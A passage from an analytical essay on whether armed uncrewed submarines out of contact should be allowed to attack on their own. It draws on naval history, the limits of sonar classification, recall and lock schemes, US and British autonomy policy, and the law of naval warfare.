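Twenty years later, a British submarine had a working communications link when its government faced a similar decision. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, the nuclear-powered submarine HMS *Conqueror* was following the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone in which Britain had said it would attack Argentine ships. An attack there required new rules of engagement, according to the Royal Naval Association's *2 May*.

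The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was with ministers and military chiefs at Chequers, her country residence, that Sunday. By her account, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, Admiral Fieldhouse told them that *Conqueror* was shadowing the cruiser and its two destroyers. According to the catalogue entry for the official record, in the Foundation's *Falklands*, the conversation took place at 11:45 GMT and widened the rules. About seven hours later *Conqueror* torpedoed the cruiser, killing 323 people.

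Popular accounts often say that the captain, Commander Chris Wreford-Brown, had asked for permission, and the NZ Herald reports that the head of the armed forces told ministers the same. But when a member of Parliament asked whether the captain had at any time requested a change in the rules so that he could sink the ship, a defence minister answered "No", according to Hansard (1984), the official record of debates. The parliamentary answer is probably the better evidence, though it came from a government already under attack over its account of the sinking. Either way, senior politicians made the decision, and a trained captain with the target within reach did not fire until they had made it.

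The new rules permitted attacks on Argentine warships outside the zone within certain geographical limits, as Thatcher told Parliament in an answer recorded in Hansard (1985). They did not order him to sink a particular ship, and he still had to judge when and how to attack. London also could not assume that he had received the change. The Ministry of Defence rebroadcast it but could not later say how many times, according to a written answer in Hansard (1984).

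Two days after the sinking, *Conqueror* signalled that it intended to return to the area. London then ordered it not to attack warships that were rescuing survivors, according to Thatcher's reply in Hansard (1984). As published, the rules of 2 May could still have allowed such an attack. Wreford-Brown might well have spared the ships without the order. An uncrewed vehicle with the same permission and no link would not have received the order, and would have had to rely on whatever instructions its programmers had included.

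The case favours human control, but that control depended on *Conqueror* being fast enough to stay with the cruiser while the British government decided. In seven hours, a ship making 13 knots travels about 90 nautical miles, while an XLUUV at 5 knots travels only 35. A government that wanted a slow vehicle to make such an attack would usually have to authorise it before knowing which ship the vehicle would meet or what diplomats would be discussing that day.

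### Nuclear missiles and the letters of last resort

Navies give captains less discretion over weapons whose use has greater political consequences. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, a captain may fire a torpedo in self-defence, but headquarters ashore plans and approves Tomahawk cruise missile strikes, and the ship only launches the missiles. Controls on nuclear missiles are stricter still.

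The captain of an American ballistic-missile submarine has no authority to start a nuclear attack. Only the president can order one, and if no order arrives, the crew does not launch. By public accounts, the order comes as a coded message, which officers compare with sealed codes before several people act together to launch. Since the late 1990s the captain has also needed a key from a safe aboard, and the combination arrives with the order.

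Britain has to plan for an attack that kills everyone who could send orders to its submarines. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine keeps a copy in a safe. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that nobody with authority remains to give orders. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so their contents stay secret. Commonly cited options are to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy, or leave the decision to the commander. British submarines are thought to lack an American-style lock that needs a code from ashore, so they depend more on the crew following procedure.

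A prime minister who chose the last of those options would be granting about the widest authority that any government has given to somebody out of contact. The letter shows that written orders can govern even the gravest decision after contact is lost. But it applies only when nobody is left to ask, whereas an XLUUV loses contact with a functioning government every time it dives. The letter also relies on people to judge whether silence means a destroyed country or a broken transmitter, and one of their checks is reportedly whether BBC radio is still on the air.

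The nuclear torpedoes of 1962 did not fit neatly into either of these two systems. The captains of the boats carrying them had ordinary discretion to defend themselves with other torpedoes, and the main barriers to firing the nuclear ones were other people. The Maritime Executive says that the captains' instructions were vague and that only the officer guarding each nuclear torpedo had the keys.

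### Whether a machine could take the captain's place

The argument from precedent is that navies accept that a captain may sink a ship without asking permission, so they should accept the same from a vehicle that performs at least as well in the same position. Besides performance, however, navies rely on the captain's training, understanding of the mission, willingness to question an order and legal responsibility, and on a crew who can object.

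Training is where a machine has the best chance of matching a captain. The 2018 guidance says "trust cannot be surged", and the Navy spends many years preparing and selecting an officer for command. A navy could test software on thousands of simulated patrols and copy it into every vehicle in the fleet. But a simulation includes only what its makers have imagined, and the 2020 guidance warns captains that combat will probably look very different from what they expect.

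A shared understanding of the mission is harder to reproduce in a machine. Phillip departed from his instructions because he understood their purpose. Stoker's superiors could tell him to "run amok" because he knew why they wanted to stop ships supplying Gallipoli, and what a naval officer would not do in the process. A programmer would have to spell out much of what those superiors left unsaid. More capable AI systems may need less detail, but a navy would then have to predict how the system will interpret a broad purpose, which is harder to test than whether it obeys a fixed list of instructions.

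The guidance also expects captains to question orders. It lists "making decisions outside the book" and saying "No" among the things that command may require. It is easy to program software not to attack outside a marked area. It is harder to program it to recognize that an order may be out of date, for instance when merchant ships have started using a route they avoided during the war. A vehicle with enough freedom to disregard an order to attack might also disregard an order to come home, so a navy could reasonably hesitate to give it that freedom.

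On a crewed submarine, other people can object. Under the 2018 guidance, the chief of the boat, the senior enlisted sailor, should give the captain "forceful backup" and, when appropriate, a dissenting view. Designers could imitate this by requiring several programs to agree before an attack, but the check would work only if the programs made different mistakes. Programs trained on the same sonar recordings might all misidentify the same ship. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov was useful because he was still on the tower and could see a signal that Savitsky had misread.

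No machine can bear legal responsibility as a captain does. Loughlin had to answer to a court for the *Awa Maru*, and a captain who knows this has a reason to take care. Somebody would still be answerable for a machine's attack, since *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* states that accountability stays with the commander who delegates. But that statement is about command by veto, in which a subordinate acts in the commander's presence or over a communications link, and the commander can intervene. The article classes the use of the Aegis system on Australian destroyers as command by veto, because the system can fire by itself under conditions a person has set in advance, while someone watches and can stop it.

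Navies have let captains attack without supervision, and have let machines such as Aegis attack under supervision. An armed XLUUV out of contact would be a machine deciding whether to attack without supervision. The closest precedent is a mine like CAPTOR, although it stayed in one place.

A machine could keep a better record than people do. The officers of the 1962 brigade kept their story quiet for decades. A vehicle could store what its sensors detected and how its software reached each decision. Investigators could examine that record if the vehicle came back.

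### Whether people would do better

Defenders of machine authority can reply that people out of contact also make terrible mistakes. Some of the danger on B-59 came from heat, bad air, exhaustion and fear, which would not have impaired a computer's judgement in the same way. A navy could also forbid an uncrewed vehicle from ever firing in self-defence, because it has no crew to protect. Under such an order, it would not have mattered whether the cannon fire counted as an armed attack.

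This is a good argument for taking people out of dangerous encounters, but a weaker one for giving machines authority to attack. By this reasoning, the safest vehicle is one that does not shoot even when it is about to be destroyed. A vehicle with orders to hunt ships could still attack the wrong one, even though it feels no fear. Fear can also restrain people. Shumkov told his subordinates on B-130 that he did not intend to use the nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did".

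A machine's error rate should be compared with a captain's, but nobody has good figures for either. Even if the rates were equal, the risks could differ. If each of four captains independently has a 1 per cent chance of making an unlawful attack in a crisis, the chance of at least one such attack is about 4 per cent, and the chance of all four is one in 100 million. If four vehicles with the same error rate run the same software and face the same misleading signal, they may all attack or all hold fire. The chance of any attack would then be only 1 per cent, but all four would attack at once. By this measure, the identical machines would be safer if a single shot could start a war, while the captains would be safer if a government could explain away one mistake but not four.

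## Whether a vehicle can identify its target alone

How often an armed vehicle attacks the wrong target depends largely on what its software can learn from sound. Sonar engineers separate three tasks. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification establishes what kind of thing it is, such as a submarine, a tanker or a school of fish. Identification establishes which vessel it is, or at least whose it is. An attacker usually needs all three, and also has to know something sonar does not measure, which is whether the vessel is a lawful target at that moment.

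### Listening and pinging

Passive sonar mainly picks up noise from the target's propeller, hull and machinery. Tyler, in *The Emergence of Low-Frequency Active Acoustics as a Critical Antisubmarine Warfare Technology* (1992), gives the condition for just detecting a target, in decibels:

(*SL* − *TL*) − (*NL* − *DI*) = *DT*.

*SL* is the loudness of the target, *TL* is the loss on the way to the receiver, *NL* is the background noise, and *DI* is the part of that noise that a directional receiver rejects. *DT* is the detection threshold, which the designer chooses. A lower threshold detects more targets but causes more false alarms.

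Submarines have become much harder to hear. Tyler cites an estimate that Soviet boats grew 30 decibels quieter between 1975 and 1988. That cuts the detection range about thirtyfold where sound spreads in all directions, and up to a thousandfold where the surface and seabed confine it. A submarine once audible at 100 nautical miles would be audible at about 3, or in the worst case 0.1.

Low-frequency sound travels farthest, but finding its direction takes a long receiver. The width of the receiver's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the receiver's length. At 50 Hz the wavelength is 30 m, so hydrophones (underwater microphones) along the side of a 12 m vehicle would give almost no indication of direction. *New Array Technologies for Target Discrimination* (Lombardo, Newhall and Feuillet, 1993) describes an American experiment in which a ship towed a line of hydrophones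 about 3.5 nautical miles long. The listening part spanned 100 wavelengths, enough for a beam about half a degree wide. Narrow beams matter because a merchant ship in the same beam as a quiet submarine drowns it out.

An XLUUV could tow a shorter line, though this would add some drag. Acoustics Today (2019) explains that the line bends when a submarine turns, and the crew loses contact unless software works out the new shape. The line also measures only a contact's bearing, so the vehicle must manoeuvre for tens of minutes to estimate the distance. A single straight line can't show whether a contact is to the left or the right. Lombardo and colleagues add that in shallow water a long array may drag on the bottom, and very low frequencies carry badly. The method therefore works worst near coasts, where a vehicle is likely to meet the most civilian traffic.

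The bending of sound that interrupts communication can also hide a submarine. DOSITS's *Between World War I and World War II* describes how sound below a warm surface layer curves down into colder water, where it travels more slowly, and leaves a shadow zone. At greater depth, pressure bends the sound back up. DOSITS's *Sound Travel in the SOFAR Channel* states that sound from a source near the surface converges every 50 to 60 km. A vehicle near the surface might therefore miss a submarine 30 km away and detect an equally loud one at 55 km, which makes loudness a poor guide to distance. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* warns that sharp temperature gradients cause systematic errors in location, and that ship wakes and marine life create false targets.

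Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Because the sound has to travel out and back, doubling the range takes 4 to 16 times as much energy, depending on how the sound spreads, and more where the water absorbs much of the sound. The pulse reaches the target after only one leg of that trip, so the target can usually detect the vehicle from farther away than the vehicle can detect the target. Fish, the seabed and the surface also return echoes, and a louder pulse makes those louder too.

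CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that giving away a vehicle's position with active sonar matters less when nobody is aboard. Its example is SHARK, a DARPA-sponsored vehicle that tracks submarines with active sonar. The paper estimates the detection range of advanced systems at tens to thousands of kilometres, which is too wide to plan with. An echo is also better evidence of a contact's position and movement than of its nationality. Tyler notes that the echo's strength varies with the angle at which the sound strikes the hull, so a large submarine seen end-on may look like a smaller one.

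### What the experiments found

Most recent public tests train neural networks on recordings of civilian ships, and some report very high scores. *A novel noise-robust and lightweight underwater acoustic target recognition method* (2026) reports 99.23 per cent accuracy from a program that needs little computing power. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) scored 0.99 out of 1 on ShipsEar, a widely used set of recordings made near the Spanish port of Vigo. But they could not check whether the test clips came from the same original recordings as the training clips. If so, the network may have learned to recognise particular recordings.

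*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurately neural networks classify ships that were not in their training data. Its DARPA-funded dataset contains 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels that passed two hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada. The networks sorted five-second clips into cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker, tug or no ship. The most accurate network was right 82.6 per cent of the time when the same ships appeared in training and testing, but only 66.5 per cent when every test ship was new. On two older datasets, using the same ships in training and testing raised accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points.

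The test conditions were also easier than those on a patrol. Hashemi and colleagues used only ships within 2 km of a hydrophone and left out clips with a second ship nearby. More recordings would help only slowly, because doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 points. At that rate, going from 66.5 to 95 per cent would take more than 2,000 times as many ships, so a large improvement would have to come from better methods.

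Identifying an individual ship is harder. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained networks on vessels recorded at several Canadian stations and tested them on other encounters with the same vessels. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested whether a network could recognise a ship from an earlier passage without having trained on that ship, which is the task a patrolling vehicle would face. Tyagi used Brazilian recordings, then repeated the test with recordings from a Canadian hydrophone network.

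| Test | Task | Ships new to the network? | New waters? | Deliberate deception? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Choose among five classes | Yes | No | No | 66.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | Name a known ship | No | No | No | just over 53% |
| Tyagi, Brazil | Match a ship to an earlier passage | Yes | No | No | 25% |
| Tyagi, Canada | The same | Yes | Yes | No | at most 1 of 17 |

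In the Brazilian test, the network ranked 98 earlier recordings by similarity, and the right ship was among the top ten about half the time. The Canadian result was no better than chance. Tyagi concludes that the method can give an analyst a shortlist but cannot identify a ship. He is the sole author and has a patent application on the method, so he had no obvious reason to understate what it can do. He could not test the method on ships that return at a different speed, which shifts the tones the network relies on.

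Classifying ships by type is also harder in new waters. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that accuracy still drops by double digits when the distance to the ship or the shape of the seabed changes.

Deception has had less study. *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* reports tests in which researchers altered the spectrograms, or pictures of sound, that the networks received. Under the stronger alterations, accuracy fell by about 70 per cent on two datasets. An enemy at sea could not normally alter data inside the vehicle's computer and would have to play a misleading sound through water that distorts it. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the networks are fragile than that such an attack would work in battle. Training networks to resist these attacks is difficult because realistic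 examples are hard to produce (*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*).

None of the experiments in the table tested whether a network could recognize a submerged submarine. Researchers label recordings of ships using the identity signals that vessels broadcast by radio, and a submarine on patrol sends none. Navies have secret recordings and may do much better, particularly at the simpler task of telling submarines from surface ships, which CAPTOR's designers attempted decades ago. The experiments also did not compare the networks with trained sonar operators, so they do not show that a machine would do worse than a crew.

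### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good classifier can raise mostly false alarms, because enemy submarines are rare among the things a vehicle detects. In a hypothetical example, 1 contact in 200 is an enemy submarine, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Out of 20,000 contacts, 100 are enemy submarines and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 199 of the other 19,900, or 1 per cent. About 32 per cent of its 294 alarms are therefore right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other contacts, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and about 83 per cent of its alarms would be right. Catching every submarine would help far less if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, because only about 33 per cent of the alarms would be right.

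In general, if *b* is the share of contacts that are enemy submarines, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other contacts that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *c* at 95 per cent, the result depends heavily on where the vehicle is.

| Enemy submarines among contacts | Alarms that are right, *f* = 1% | Alarms that are right, *f* = 0.1% |
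|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 32% | 83% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 32% |

Using the same invented values as in the earlier comparison, if alarms are right 32 per cent of the time, delegating is better than asking permission only if a mistaken attack does less than about a third as much harm as a successful one does good. If alarms are right 83 per cent of the time, that limit rises to about three times.

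A vehicle could listen again before attacking. If the two results were independent, requiring two alarms would cut the wrongly flagged share from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and about 98 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the errors Hashemi and colleagues found are not independent. Knowing which ship made a sound helped considerably in predicting whether the network would classify it correctly, which suggests that a network that misclassifies a ship once will tend to do so again. Listening for hours could therefore increase the vehicle's confidence in a wrong classification.

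A navy would also struggle to prove that a classifier's false-alarm rate was low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 vessel in 1,000, the navy would have to test it on about 3,000 different vessels with no false alarms. It could do this with merchant ships, but not with the neutral and allied submarines that the vehicle is most likely to confuse with an enemy's, because the world has fewer than 3,000 submarines.

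### When the class is right and the target is wrong

Several of the worst mistakes could happen even if the classifier worked as designed. Countries export submarines, and Kilo-class boats serve in the navies of Russia, China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam. Correctly identifying a submarine as a Kilo would therefore not establish which navy it belonged to. The vehicle would need to recognise the individual boat, as Tyagi's network was designed to do with merchant ships, and the vehicle's owners would need an earlier recording of that boat. Sending an acoustic signal asking the contact to identify itself would reveal the vehicle's presence.

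An allied submarine raises a similar problem. Separate patrol areas reduce the risk, but a vehicle out of contact may not learn that an ally's area has changed. Its owners may also lack good recordings of the ally's boats, because navies closely guard information about how their submarines sound.

A merchant ship may no longer sound like its old recordings after wear, a refit or a change of load. An enemy might also disguise a vessel's sound. CSIS mentions SandShark, a very small underwater vehicle with decoy capabilities. A decoy that sounds like a submarine would at worst waste a torpedo if no other vessel were nearby, but near a ferry it could draw the torpedo towards the passengers.

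A ship that has surrendered may sound the same as it did before, so a classifier could identify it correctly and the attack would still be unlawful. A disabled vessel may have gone quiet, in which case passive sonar could lose it, and an active sonar echo would not show whether its crew could still fight. Someone with a periscope or a radio has a better chance of finding out, though people also attack ships they should have spared, as happened to the *Awa Maru* in fog.

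The gravest mistake would be to take an SSBN for an attack submarine, because the government that owned it might believe that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. The two types can be very hard to tell apart. The US Navy converted four of its Ohio-class SSBNs to carry conventional cruise missiles, so submarines of almost identical design had different roles. An adversary's classifier could identify the class correctly without determining whether the boat carried nuclear weapons. SSBNs are also few and very quiet, so there is little data for training a classifier to recognise them.

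### Small areas and short lists

Supporters of delegation can answer much of this by pointing out that a navy can confine the vehicle to an area that civilian ships have left and let it attack only submerged contacts whose sound matches one of a few recorded signatures. With fewer bystanders, enemy submarines would make up a larger proportion of the contacts. If that proportion rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the share of alarms in the example that were correct would rise from 32 to 83 per cent with no improvement in the software. A short list of signatures should also cut false alarms, but it would let some real targets pass.

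This reply is strongest against the concern that the vehicle will confuse surface traffic with its target. Even there, the vehicle has to infer from sound that a contact is submerged, which *surface and underwater target classification under limited sample* describes as a significant challenge, particularly in shallow water where labelled recordings are scarce. The vehicle also has to determine that it is inside its area, and an unmeasured current can carry it miles outside.

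Restrictions do much less to prevent errors involving submarines. A neutral submarine, a stray allied one or an SSBN may enter the area, and with fewer merchant ships there, submarines will account for a larger share of the remaining errors. The vehicle cannot tell from a signature list that a crew has surrendered. The proportion of enemy vessels in the area can also change after the vehicle leaves port. If a ceasefire sends the enemy's submarines home while the vehicle is out of contact, every alarm the classifier raises will be false, even though it is as accurate as before.

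## Human control through limits set before departure

A ceasefire does not change the behavior of a vehicle that has not received word of it. People ashore cannot watch or stop its attack, so they control it through limits set before departure and during the few moments when it makes contact. Some of these limits work through weeks without contact, but others depend on a signal, and the designers have to decide what happens if the signal never comes.

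### Areas, clocks and target lists

Planners store the boundary of the permitted area in the vehicle's computer, and the software blocks firing if the vehicle's estimated position lies outside it. Because the estimate may be wrong, a careful designer moves the boundary inward by the largest likely error. Suppose the area is a square 60 nautical miles on a side, and an unmeasured current adds up to 12 miles of error a day. After one day without a position fix, the safe part is a square 36 miles on a side, or 36 per cent of the original area. After two days it is 4 per cent, and after two and a half days nothing is left. A vehicle close enough to the seabed to measure its speed by sonar would build up error much more slowly. The designer must also allow for the torpedo's reach, since a torpedo fired just inside the boundary may explode outside it.

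A time limit works without a communications link or a position fix. A simple circuit, preferably separate from the main computer, cuts power to the firing mechanism at a set time. The circuit could fail, but planners are more likely to set too long a limit. A patrol area 500 nautical miles away takes just over four days to reach at 5 knots, so a 72-hour permission to fire that began at departure would expire on the way. Planners would instead start the clock on arrival, so they would have to judge conditions at least four days ahead.

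A target list can allow the vehicle to attack only what it recognises as listed, or to attack anything except what it recognises as protected, such as a hospital ship. The first approach is safer because the vehicle leaves unrecognised contacts alone. Both depend on how accurately the software classifies contacts.

### Unlocking and recall

A weapon lock keeps the torpedoes unarmed until the vehicle receives a valid signal. Under a recall system, the vehicle stays armed until it receives a signal to stop. If no message gets through, only the vehicle with the recall system can still attack.

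Each signal must be hard to forge and must carry a date or serial number so that an enemy cannot record it and replay it later. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which a 100-bit-per-second acoustic link sends in about five seconds. An enemy who captured a vehicle could not use the data stored in it to forge such a signature. But the long-range acoustic system that the US Navy requested in 2023 limits urgent messages to 64 bytes, so the signature would leave no room for the order itself. A shorter code would fit, but the vehicle would have to carry the secret key used to create it.

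A person who sends an unlocking signal by one-way broadcast knows whether the war is still going on, but not what the vehicle has found. The sender can therefore decide whether the vehicle may attack anything that day, but cannot choose to spare a particular ship.

Locks also have a military drawback. An enemy who destroyed the shore transmitter could disarm every vehicle that depended on it. A navy that expects to lose its transmitters early in a war therefore has a reason to prefer recall, but nobody could stop the vehicles once the transmitters were lost.

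### A recall with 72 hours between contacts

If a vehicle comes up for orders every 72 hours and its government sends a recall at a random moment, the recall will take 36 hours on average to reach it, and at most 72. At 6 knots, the vehicle can travel up to 432 nautical miles between contacts.

The vehicle may attack something during the wait. If it meets contacts that match its target list at random, at an average rate *λ*, and checks in at intervals of *T*, the chance that it meets at least one before it receives the recall is

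1 − (1 − exp(−*λT*)) / (*λT*).

If a vehicle has one such contact every ten days on average (an invented rate), the chance that it meets a target before receiving the recall is about 14 per cent. For ten vehicles with staggered check-ins, the chance that at least one does so is about 77 per cent. A government with ten vehicles could therefore agree to a ceasefire, send the recall at once, and probably still attack someone afterwards. Checking in every 12 hours would cut the chance to about 2.5 per cent for one vehicle and 22 per cent for ten, but would expose each vehicle six times as often.

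The 72-hour maximum also depends on every check-in working. If one in five fails, the average wait rises to 54 hours, and one recall in 25 takes more than 144 hours. Designers can restore the maximum by combining recall with a lock, so that each successful check-in permits attacks for only the next 72 hours. A vehicle with a broken antenna would still be at sea, but it could no longer fire after that period. Governments could then set a ceasefire to begin 72 hours after they signed it, although the fighting could continue until then.

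### What to do when contact fails

A vehicle that misses a check-in can lock its weapons and continue surveillance, return to base, or surface and call for help. It first has to detect that something is wrong, which is difficult when silence is normal. A communication schedule makes this easier because it sets the time after which silence is unexpected.

Locking the weapons is the safest response for bystanders, but it gives the enemy a way to disarm the vehicle. Jamming a satellite link for an hour at the right time could put an XLUUV out of action for days. Surfacing could let the enemy capture the vehicle and its torpedoes in enemy waters or cause a collision in a shipping lane, and it is impossible under ice. A vehicle that sinks itself leaves explosives on the seabed, and UNIDIR asks whether governments should have to recover such weapons once their missions end.

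Flooding or a software crash that stops the vehicle from receiving messages may also stop its computer from locking the torpedoes. This is a good reason to have the lock close when power or a regular signal disappears, instead of waiting for a command. The lock offers no protection once a torpedo has left the tube.

### US Directive 3000.09

The United States has the best-known public rules on such weapons. It first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. A new version may therefore have replaced the 2023 text.

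The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, as saying that the policy neither prohibits developing any particular weapon system nor covers science and technology research.

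The main categories of weapon depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

A particular flotilla could count as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not. An XLUUV with permission to attack any Kilo-class submarine in its area would therefore count as autonomous, even if its target list were short. The table applies the definitions to undersea weapons.

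| Weapon and orders | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo fired at a submarine that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| XLUUV that can attack only one submarine, selected before departure | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not |
| XLUUV that may attack any submarine of a given type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel against incoming torpedoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
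| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

In the second row, much depends on what the vehicle can recognise. A person has chosen the target, but the software has to pick out that submarine by its sound, and in the public tests described earlier, networks were poor at recognising individual ships.

The directive's exclusion of mines leaves an even larger gap under water. The directive doesn't define a mine, so the exclusion presumably covers the Hammerhead, which contains a torpedo but which the Navy classes as a mine. An XLUUV that chose where to lay Hammerheads might also be exempt from the senior review, on the argument that it never engages a target itself.

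The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's policy chief take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must get more input from an operator or break off the attack, and an uncrewed submarine out of contact could only break off.

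Some of the other conditions are hard to meet when a submarine is out of contact for weeks. Before the weapon enters service, the officials must confirm that operators receive clear feedback on its status and can deactivate its functions, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limits for these conditions, so the officials could accept or reject a check-in every three days.

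An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or operating environment changes substantially. A vehicle approved for hunting submarines in deep water would need one before moving to a crowded strait. However, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which are common in war. Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for the waivers to be limited and the reviews to be made public. As long as the reviews stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an armed XLUUV has passed one.

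### The rule for weapons that lose contact

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's rules required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not select and attack new targets by themselves when communications weakened or failed. They could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

The 2023 text no longer contains that sentence, but its definitions have much the same effect. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review. Officials could already approve autonomous weapons under the 2012 version, and Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Removing the sentence still matters somewhat, because it gave engineers a plain default for when contact fails, which they now have to infer from the definitions.

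Practice may also be looser than official policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by congressional auditors of ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, as the department's guidelines on responsible AI encourage. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The survey was small, covered more than weapons and included projects at an early stage, so it is weak evidence about any particular UUV. Still, monitoring will be harder for a vehicle at sea than for most of the systems in the survey.

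American policy seems to be moving towards more delegation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and under which fast-moving wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither human monitoring nor a human in the loop suits a silent submarine, because both need a communications link.

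Some members of Congress want firmer rules. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write parts of the directive into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill does not explain what human judgement would consist of, which is the most important question for uncrewed submarines.

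In 2015, UNIDIR found that few other governments had published comparable rules. Britain did so in 2022, in a policy that rejects weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence says this can mean supervising a system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so an XLUUV with a well-chosen area, time limit and target list might satisfy the policy without any communications link. The British policy sounds stricter than the American one because it rules something out, but it does not set out a review as detailed.

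### Applying the law of war in advance

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. UNIDIR says these rules undisputedly apply at sea, although few treaties explain how.

UNIDIR thought attackers could already distinguish enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty. The public tests described earlier do not show that a machine working alone can do so with that certainty.

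Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, because both the military advantage of an attack and the likely harm to civilians can change. Sinking a troop transport may bring a large advantage on the first day of a battle and almost none after the enemy has begun to withdraw. The likely harm depends on who is aboard or nearby, and sonar cannot determine how many passengers a ship is carrying. Planners can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the vehicle to attacking submerged warships. If they also allow attacks on merchant ships that carry troops, nobody can work out before departure whether each attack would be proportionate.

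The duty to take precautions continues during an attack. Under the San Remo Manual, a summary of naval law that experts published in 1994, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, people may never realize this. A government could argue that the attack begins when people send the vehicle out, and that they took their precautions then. But this would let a navy avoid the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon it cannot call off, which seems odd.

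A navy can declare an exclusion zone in advance as a precaution. UNIDIR notes that, under certain conditions, this can shift some of the responsibility for avoiding harm onto vessels not involved in the war. It does not make every ship inside the zone a lawful target. The enemy can also infer from a published zone roughly where the vehicle is, so a navy has to give up some secrecy to warn civilians properly.

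People remain responsible for the consequences. The US directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The legal doctrine of command responsibility fits less well, because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime. An officer who knowingly sent a vehicle into a ferry route without adequate limits could be directly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when several people contributed to a mistake, such as the officer who drew the area, the analyst who chose the signatures and the officials who approved the software, because each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. UNIDIR also asks how anyone could verify that a commander had exercised control over a vehicle that was out of contact.

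### Warship or weapon

These duties partly depend on the vehicle's legal status. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears their markings, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An XLUUV has no crew aboard, and the argument that its operators ashore are its crew is less convincing when they do not know where it is.

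As a warship, the vehicle would have immunity from seizure and a clear right to take part in attacks. It would also have a vessel's duties to help shipwrecked people and to spare an enemy ship that has signalled its surrender. UNIDIR thinks autonomous craft are unlikely to fulfil either duty, because they have no room for survivors and their sensors may miss the many ways a crew can surrender.

Calling the vehicle a weapon makes it clearer that the people who deploy it are responsible, which UNIDIR counts as an advantage. The vehicle would have no duty to rescue anyone, but it would also have a weaker claim to immunity if a foreign navy lifted it out of the water. Governments may be tempted to call a vehicle a warship when someone seizes it and a weapon when it leaves survivors in the sea.

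Under either label, a vehicle could help survivors by reporting the position of the sinking, so that its owners could send a ship or tell the enemy where to look. The vehicle has already lost much of its secrecy by firing a torpedo, and a 200-bit message with the position takes two seconds to send over the acoustic link in the earlier example. A government that required such a message would fulfil part of the purpose of the rescue duty without settling the legal question.

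### The UN talks

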